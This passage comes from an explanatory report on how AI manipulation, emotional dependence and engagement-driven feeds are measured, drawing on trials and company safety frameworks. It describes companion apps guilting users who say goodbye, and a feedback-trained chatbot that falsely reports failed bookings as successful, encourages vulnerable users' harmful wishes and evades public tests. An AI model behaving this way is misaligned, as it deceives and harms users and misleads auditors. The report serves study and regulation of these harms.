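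The counts also depend on the judging model. On clear examples, its labels matched those of university experts 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier judge had flagged, its labels matched those of lay raters only 57.3% of the time. Akbulut and colleagues then asked experts to label a few of the hard cases. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judging model and about −0.05 with the lay raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So if a law allowed manipulative tactics in, say, 5% of replies, whether a system complied would depend heavily on who judged the borderline cases.

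Participants in India were more likely than those in Britain or the United States to take the actions on policy and health, although their views strengthened less often. But for these comparisons the researchers pooled people who had read flip cards with people who had talked to Gemini. The results therefore show that people in the three countries responded differently to the experiments as a whole, but not whether Gemini itself had a stronger effect in one country than in another.

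### Auditing the output alone

In an output audit, testers write prompts, collect the system's replies, and have people or another model mark those that contain a manipulative tactic. Because the audit needs no human participants, testers can repeat it for every new version of a product without exposing anyone to manipulation.

DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues released in 2025, is an early audit that looks for manipulative design in single replies, including sycophancy and tactics for keeping users in the conversation. Newer audits cover whole conversations. Akbulut and colleagues mention OpenDeception, in which AI models play both sides of a conversation, and PersuSafety, which checks whether a model refuses to help with unethical persuasion and whether outside pressure changes its behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues object that many of these tests take place in artificial games, and that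 no test of a model's output can show whether a person would have changed their mind.

*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and Khan, 2025) tested how well models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 detect manipulative text across seven categories of harm. Scores ranged from 65.2% to 89.7%, and the models were consistently weak at recognising text that undermines a person's autonomy. Although these models are now old, the weakness matters for any audit that uses a model as its judge, because undermining autonomy is close to what many people mean by manipulation.

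An audit's scope also depends on its list of tactics. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes patterns that affect what users believe, how long they stay and what they decide. A list designed for elections could miss a chatbot that never misleads users but keeps prolonging conversations.

The measured rate of manipulation also depends on whether replies, conversations or users are counted. At a rate of 8.8% of replies, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one manipulative tactic if every reply carried the same independent risk. A threshold therefore has to specify which unit it applies to.

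A measurement of manipulation also has to specify what the model was doing. When Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini simply help simulated users reach a decision, the judging model found manipulative tactics in 1.9% of replies. This is the closest they came to measuring propensity in ordinary use. At such low rates, the judge's errors become important. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a hundred, about half of that 1.9% would be false alarms.

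### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), the source of the earlier finding about companion apps and farewells, combined an output audit with randomised experiments. It first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, people did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, and more often in longer ones.

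For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chatted with a companion app for four exchanges. They then sent one of a set of farewells and classified the app's reply. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively 118 times out of 200, Talkie 114 times, Replika 62, Character.ai 53 and Chai 27. Across these five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The sixth app, Flourish, a well-being product run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

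The contrast with Flourish fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but a single app is weak evidence. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters that the apps displayed. Some of these may have been playing a possessive role, so the figures reflect those characters as much as the apps' general design. The two people who classified the replies agreed almost perfectly, but they used the same definitions, one of which covers any reply that makes users feel they are leaving too soon. A friend might say something like that without manipulating anyone.

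In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers built, then sent it a farewell. The companion answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

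| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The abstract reports up to 14 times as much engagement, a ratio that is high partly because people who got a neutral goodbye did almost nothing afterwards. The curiosity hook ("one more thing") had an effect on how long people stayed that was well above the conventional threshold for a large effect (Cohen's d = 1.02), but the difference was only 82 seconds.

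In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, as they might with a person. A company that recorded only time spent and messages sent would have counted all of this as engagement.

The curiosity hook kept people longest but did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit. A regulator who waited for complaints would hear about the companion that grabs people's arms and probably miss the curiosity hook. When asked directly, however, participants rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary of the research, adds that people who perceived an intent to manipulate were less likely to stay out of curiosity. Teaching users to recognise the tactic might therefore protect them.

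According to De Freitas and colleagues, curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt did not. Guilt did not explain it even after appeals that seemed designed to make people feel guilty. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, and it raised curiosity but not enjoyment.

In the main experiment, the neutral reply closed the conversation, while most of the manipulative ones invited an answer. A harmless question, such as which film the user had meant earlier, might also have kept people for another minute. The experiment didn't test this, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from simply inviting an answer. The participants had also only just met the companion, and the study didn't follow them over several weeks. It therefore shows that these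 replies delay a single exit, but not whether they keep customers or eventually drive them away.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

A few AI companies have set their own thresholds for serious manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

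Under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to result in severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI. The framework gives no number for "substantially" or "severe" and still labels the level exploratory. A model that reaches it needs safeguards and a documented argument that it is safe before the company releases it to the public.

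The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses the model to harm others. A companion that became manipulative because its training rewarded long conversations would not fit that description well. The 2026 version added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind applied this tier to biological and similar weapons and to models that might escape human control, but not to manipulation.

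Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with 610 participants in Britain, using the same basic design as the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. According to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model influenced people more than flip cards did on most measures, but the results were not close to the alert threshold, a warning point set below the critical level. The published results do not include the effect size that would have set off the alert.

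Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to manipulate. Google DeepMind based its decision mainly on finding no significant difference in how much the two models influenced people. But as Lakens's work on equivalence tests explains, a non-significant difference isn't evidence that the models were equally effective. The test included at most a few hundred people per model, so it could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. Anyone who cares about the attempts themselves would also consider the more frequent use of manipulative tactics a deterioration, regardless of its effect on people.

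Google has released newer models since, including Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. King says the company plans to study manipulation through audio, video and images, and manipulation by models that can act on a user's behalf. It is also looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from Elon Musk's company xAI, also lists manipulation, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, among the dangerous capabilities the company tests for.

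In April 2025 OpenAI went in the opposite direction and removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Google DeepMind's framework. The first version had tracked persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk, and the o1 rating that Chen and colleagues criticised came from it. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. The revised framework covers only risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm is severe, measurable, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual changes in what people believe would rarely meet the last condition. That is a coherent reason for leaving persuasion out of a framework about catastrophes, but it also means that a large increase in a model's persuasiveness would not by itself trigger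 the framework's safeguards.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess. The chapter is mainly concerned with manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code, like the Act, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

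The code requires companies to define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, but sets no common level for manipulation. Two companies could therefore get the same result from the same trial and reach different conclusions about whether to release their models. OpenAI has signed the code, so it still has to assess manipulation for the European market. The maker of a small companion app that runs on another company's model has no such duty under the code, regardless of how the app responds when users say goodbye.

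## Measuring emotional dependence and mental health

Researchers mostly measure emotional dependence with questionnaires, because testers can't spot it in a single reply the way they can spot a guilt-inducing farewell. Many of these questionnaires come from older research on loneliness, depression and addiction.

### The questionnaires

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) report month-long trials that together used most of the common measures. The first four measures in this table cover a person's life in general, and the last three cover their relationship with a chatbot.

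| Measure | What people report | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (UCLA scale, short version) | How often statements such as "I lack companionship" apply to them | 1 to 4 per item |
| Social contact (Lubben scale) | For example, how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month | 0 to 5 per item |
| Anxiety and depression (PHQ-4) | How often in the past two weeks they felt down or could not stop worrying | 0 to 3 per item, 12 in total |
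| General well-being (WHO-5) | How much of the past two weeks they felt cheerful | 0 to 100 in total |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Distress when apart from it, and a feeling of needing it | 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use | Compulsive or excessive use, and the harm it does | 1 to 5 |
| Separation distress | How sad they feel when conversations end | 0 to 100 |

Researchers have long used the general scales, but scores on them change slowly. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people's loneliness at the start strongly predicted their loneliness four weeks later, so a month may be too short for a real effect to show. Some items are also poor measures. The short UCLA loneliness scale includes the statement "I am an outgoing person", but outgoing people can be lonely.

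A different problem with the chatbot scales is that nobody can depend on a chatbot before using it. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, so any dependence that formed in that week became part of the baseline. Average dependence was then 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, and average problematic use was 1.20. When nearly everyone scores at the bottom of a scale, the average can hardly fall. There can still be a few severe cases, but there is no accepted cut-off for counting them.

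### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

Spending a lot of time with a chatbot is poor evidence of dependence. Fang and colleagues cite research finding that intensely involved online gamers did better psychologically than lonely people who played casually. Word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion in the 21-day trial reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), but few people would call the word-game players emotionally dependent.

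Distress at a chatbot's absence is stronger evidence of dependence, but it is also a normal part of attachment. People miss their friends, and we don't usually consider that a problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that in healthy human relationships, attachment grows as the early excitement fades, and the relationship brings real benefits. Distress at a chatbot's absence is more worrying if using the chatbot never brings such benefits.

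Loss of control and displaced relationships, the two signs of emotional dependence in the earlier definition, are closer to what legislators fear. Displacement is hard to measure because the loneliest users may have no relationships left to displace. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a 2026 study of relational risks in AI companionship, describes a participant who felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. A questionnaire on social contact could show no change for that person.

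The dependence scale that Fang and colleagues used covers distress and felt need, so a high score does not establish loss of control or displacement. The problematic-use scale comes closer to measuring loss of control, and the Lubben scale comes closer to measuring displacement. A regulator would need all three scales, ideally with some record of what people do when they lose access to the AI system.

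### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes with three kinds of conversation. People used text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Some could discuss whatever they liked, while others got a new personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or a new impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology).

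After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice ended the month less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People who discussed personal topics ended it slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who had open-ended conversations. The coefficients for these differences ranged from 0.03 to 0.11, which is small whether they are in scale points or standard deviations.

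People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how much time each person spent, so the chatbot may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and felt lonelier at the end because of the separation. "Heavy" use was also modest in this trial, where the average was about five minutes a day and the highest was 28.

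Adjusting for time spent weakens even the comparison between voice and text. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical voice users with text users who are keener than most. If keen users are more prone to dependence, text will look worse even if it does no more harm. Comparing everyone in each group, regardless of time spent, would have avoided this problem.

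Across all nine conditions, loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Making a model seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's manner can cause attachment. They used a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to some trait. Here the trait was relationship-seeking, which includes joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived experiences and gradually confiding in the user. The vector changes the model's activity while it writes:

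steered activity = normal activity + λ × relationship-seeking vector

The number λ sets how warm the model is, like the dose of a drug. The researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal (λ = −1) to extremely warm (λ = +1). They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks of short conversations every weekday. They also randomised whether participants discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations.

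Liking and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose (λ of about 0.5), and people found the warmest version somewhat off-putting. A rule that restricted only extreme displays of affection could therefore miss the designs people become most attached to. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 behaved as if λ were 0.28.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Yet people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more separation distress over the month, and at the end they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between "liking" and "wanting", a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

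There is good evidence that relationship-seeking increased wanting, because the researchers randomly assigned how relationship-seeking each person's model was. The evidence that wanting grew over time is weaker. Separation distress rose in every group, including those with cold models, and mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Some of them may simply have been sorry that the study was ending. Distress rose faster with relationship-seeking models, but that difference only just reached statistical significance.

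Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the model. The 44% who did so had reported much more separation distress than the rest, which suggests that the questionnaire measured real feelings. But the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the distant ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

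Kirk and colleagues then sorted all participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal that dependence is forming. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, and one for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. A case here does not mean that someone has a disorder, although the figures resemble those regulators use for drugs. Because every participant was placed in one of the four groups, a slight rise in wanting and a slight fall in liking were apparently enough to count as a case.

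Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on mental health. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial could rule out a difference as small as 0.1 between warm and distant models. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month very slightly worse off than those who discussed policy.

Memory also had little effect. It made people see the model as slightly more of a friend, but had no detectable effect on how much they liked it or on their mental health. Relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised even to people whose model had no memory. The participants were adults who chatted for a few minutes a day, so the result does not show how memory would affect a child over a year. Still, it is a reason to doubt that the default ban on memory in the proposed KIDS Act would reduce dependence as much as the restriction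 on simulated relationships.

### Sycophantic advice

A chatbot can also affect people's relationships by taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Afterwards, this group felt more in the right than the others by about one point on a seven-point scale, and was half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

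In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. The effects were larger in these experiments, and did not depend significantly on whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or on whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI. A requirement to tell users that they are talking to a machine would therefore probably do little to reduce the effects of sycophancy.

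Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions within minutes and did not track whether anyone apologised. The "dependence" in their title means that people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, which is much weaker than emotional dependence as defined here.

In the imagined conflicts, the other reply agreed with the Reddit users' criticism, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that took no side. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have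 come from the criticism.

In a longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues also gave 1,364 Americans a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly situations where the user was considering something unwise. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20).

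Most of the other outcomes did not change. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one did, felt about as well understood by friends and family, and were no less humble about their own opinions. So the trial did not find that the chatbot displaced relationships within three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seemed less satisfying because the chatbot offered understanding without effort. When another 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

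### Lonely people choose chatbots

Surveys often find that people who confide in chatbots are worse off than those who don't. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions. But lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI companion in the first place. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research describing a loop in which loneliness leads people to use a companion and continued use isolates them further.

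Following the same people over time helps to establish whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and its results depended on how loneliness was measured. When the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected people later felt.

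Even if chatbot use clearly rose before loneliness did, that would not prove that one caused the other, because a third event, such as losing a job, can raise chatbot use first and loneliness later. Researchers can adjust for such events only if they know about them. The same problem limits the quasi-experiments on social media data in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, because nobody assigned people to use a companion.

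### Adding a chatbot and taking it away

The largest trial so far addresses self-selection. In France, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a random half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those who had the conversations found them pleasant, but ended the month lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the others. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

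Self-selection can't explain this result, but the effects may be small. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation might leave someone "slightly less inclined" to go out. The task may also have contributed, since dwelling on a personal problem every day for a month could lower a person's mood whether they discussed it with a chatbot or wrote about it in a diary, and the trial had no diary group for comparison.

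Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from using AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the blocking ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or on wider well-being.

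These participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical questions, and only about 3% of their conversation topics involved relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the two weeks they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. An AI system can apparently displace human contact without users becoming emotionally dependent on it, so a threshold for dependence would miss this effect.

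The trial has several weaknesses. In the two-week group, 86% of people completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group. If happier people in the one-day group were more likely to drop out, that group would look lonelier than it really was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. They also accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users. Even so, about a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had not fully complied, despite a bonus of $80. That is a rough measure of how hard it is to stop, although some of them may just have needed the assistant for work.

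Two weeks later, people in the two-week group said they were using AI much less than the others, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference. A rule that relied on users' own estimates of their use could easily give wrong results.

The French trial and the deactivation trial found effects in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than either provides alone. Their results are compatible with the null result of Kirk and colleagues, because comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one cannot reveal harm that both do, the way comparing either with ordinary life can.

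*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial at several universities of Flourish, the well-being app that gave no manipulative farewells in the audit described earlier. Students who had access to the app did slightly better over time on loneliness, belonging and positive mood. The standardised effects on loneliness and belonging were only 0.03 and 0.04, but the analysis included students who hardly used the app. A rule that treated all emotional conversation with AI as harmful would also apply to Flourish.

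### Relief now, loneliness later

Many people feel better right after talking to a chatbot, and this is among the better supported findings. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) presents companions as a way of coping with loneliness. But immediate relief is a poor predictor of later effects. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot improved mood more than the journal did at the time, but after two weeks only the students who had texted another student were less lonely.

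Students in that trial showed little sign of craving. UBC Psychology reports that, after it ended, those with a human partner were the most likely to keep up the routine, and those with the chatbot were less likely to.

A company that measures only immediate effects can also mistake a temporary drop in well-being for lasting harm. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Discussing a problem lowered people's well-being at first, but two to three weeks later there was no difference between the groups.

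About 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so it apparently influenced what they did without making them better or worse off. This figure calls for cautious interpretation because 60% of those who had talked about hobbies also said they had followed advice. People also don't accept everything they hear. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

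Combining such outcomes into one score would hide cases where they move in opposite directions. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, personal conversations raised loneliness and lowered dependence, so an average of the two could have shown no effect. Each outcome should have its own threshold for emotional harm, and some measurements should be taken weeks after people stop using the AI system or use it less.

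### The missing trials on adolescents

Like the persuasion trials, most of these trials studied only adults. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) studied 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Each participant read two conversations about an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot spoke like a committed friend, and in the other it was informative and made clear that it was not human. The adolescents more often preferred the friend-like chatbot and found it more trustworthy and emotionally closer, though no more helpful. It appealed especially to socially or emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

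This experiment measured first impressions, and none of the adolescents used the chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults' first impressions of a friendly chatbot poorly predicted how much they liked it a month later. Only a longer study could establish whether adolescents would also lose interest or would become attached faster than adults. Such a study would have to expose some adolescents to the design that Kim and colleagues suspect of encouraging emotional reliance.

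## Feeds and chatbots trained to hold attention

Companies often train a system to raise some number, such as minutes watched or thumbs-up ratings, and the training reinforces whatever raises it. Users can become angry or dependent as a result, though few companies intend this. The effect on users depends on how well the number matches what is good for them.

### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, the recommender starts with a pool of posts it could show. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this person is to click, reply or keep watching. The recommender multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. It then records what the person does, which the company uses to train the model further.

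Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's recommender predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. A much simpler recommender might use this formula:

score = 1 × chance of a click + 10 × chance of a reply + 2 × expected minutes of attention

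The following figures are invented. The last column shows how much the user would say they wanted to see each post, from 1 to 5.

| Post | Click | Reply | Minutes | Score | User's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger mocks the user's political party | 10% | 25% | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1 |
| A guide to repairing a bicycle | 20% | 2% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| A friend's news about a new job | 50% | 5% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5 |

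The formula ranks the posts in the reverse order of the user's ratings. The insult comes first because the user may well reply to it, and a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. If the company cut the weight on replies from 10 to 1, the bicycle guide would come first and the friend's news would still be last.

Training the model on the results can make this worse. If the user replies to the insult, the model will predict more replies to similar posts and the recommender will show more of them. The model learns much less about posts that the user never sees.

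Milli and colleagues tested whether real rankings and real preferences disagree like this. In February 2023, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's recommender would have shown first to each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Overall, they liked the recommender's choices slightly better (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones (by 0.18). The people who wrote those political tweets also seemed much angrier (0.75), and the tweets made readers angrier too (0.37). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

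One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from. A company with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

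### Changing what people want

A recommender trained to maximise engagement over months can get more of it by changing people's tastes, whereas one that chooses each post for its immediate score takes those tastes as given. Suppose a user watches a varied feed for 5 minutes a day. They would watch a feed of conspiracy videos for only 3 minutes a day at first, but after five days they would acquire a taste for it and watch for 8. Over 30 days, the varied feed gets 150 minutes and the conspiracy feed gets 215. A recommender that considers only immediate engagement would not show the conspiracy videos, because they get less viewing on the first day. One trained by trial and error on monthly totals could learn to show them without anyone at the company intending it.

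Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, turn this concern into something a company could calculate before releasing a recommender. They describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the user chooses as another list, xₜ. The user's engagement is the product of the two:

engagement = uₜ · xₜ

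The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If a user's interest is 0.8 in cooking and 0.2 in politics, a purely political video (0 for cooking, 1 for politics) gives an engagement of 0.2. If months of political videos change the user's interests to 0.3 and 0.9, the same video gives an engagement of 0.9. An ordinary engagement metric would show this as an improvement in the feed, although only the user has changed.

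People's tastes also change for other reasons, so the calculation needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the preferences the same person would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. Writing those preferences as nₜ, the distance between the two is:

distance = sum over time of the average of (uₜ · xₜ − nₜ · xₜ)

If the user's interests under the random feed would have been 0.7 in cooking and 0.3 in politics, the political video adds 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 to the distance. A large distance means people enjoy the feed mainly because of how it has changed them.

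Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users, whose preferences they could observe directly. The table shows how engaging the items were, measured by three sets of preferences: the users' final preferences, their initial ones, and the ones they would have had with a random feed.

| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
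| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, by serving items that the same users would otherwise have disliked. The short-sighted one also shifted users' preferences, but less. Adding a penalty largely solved the problem, but it reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the recommender that planned ahead without one. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, though a company might disagree.

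A company with real users would have to infer their preferences from records of what the feed offered and what they chose. It could then simulate how those users would respond to a new recommender. In the tests, this method correctly rated recommenders with the penalty above those without it. But for one recommender without the penalty, it estimated a combined score of 7.17 across the three measures when the true figure was 3.36. An error that large might not change which of two designs a company chooses, but it would be a serious problem if the law set a fixed limit.

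The simulation shows that the incentive can lead a recommender to shift users' preferences, but it doesn't show that real recommenders do this. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to reward such shifts, by making simulated users with certain tastes more predictable. The random feed is also a debatable standard, because someone who discovers jazz through a good recommender and loves it for life would count as having shifted. The researchers accept that their method will flag some harmless changes, and intend it to identify recommenders that need a closer look.

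### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' ratings in much the same way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the effects of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had simulated users talk to a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and give its replies a thumbs up or down. They then trained the model on these ratings, ran new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle.

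Some users asked the chatbot to book travel, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. Since users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In conversations that resembled therapy, users described a temptation such as taking drugs and approved when the chatbot encouraged them. The model started with ordinary safety training and almost never did this at first, but it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

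Real users wouldn't all reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the details didn't describe those users as gullible.

An average across all users would hide this, because even if the model behaved badly in every conversation with the vulnerable 2%, its overall rate would be only 2%. That is close to the rate Akbulut and colleagues found when Gemini was simply helping simulated users make decisions. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to distinguish the model trained with 2% vulnerable users from the original model. An audit would have to include simulated users who resemble the vulnerable ones, but the auditors may not know which users are vulnerable.

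The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice, even when these made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

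Because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, the study doesn't show how many real users would. But Cheng and colleagues found that real people do reward flattery, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' ratings. There is less evidence about chatbots that plan over long relationships. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation and did not see much more harm than with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. Better training methods could lead to more harm.

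### Experiments on real feeds

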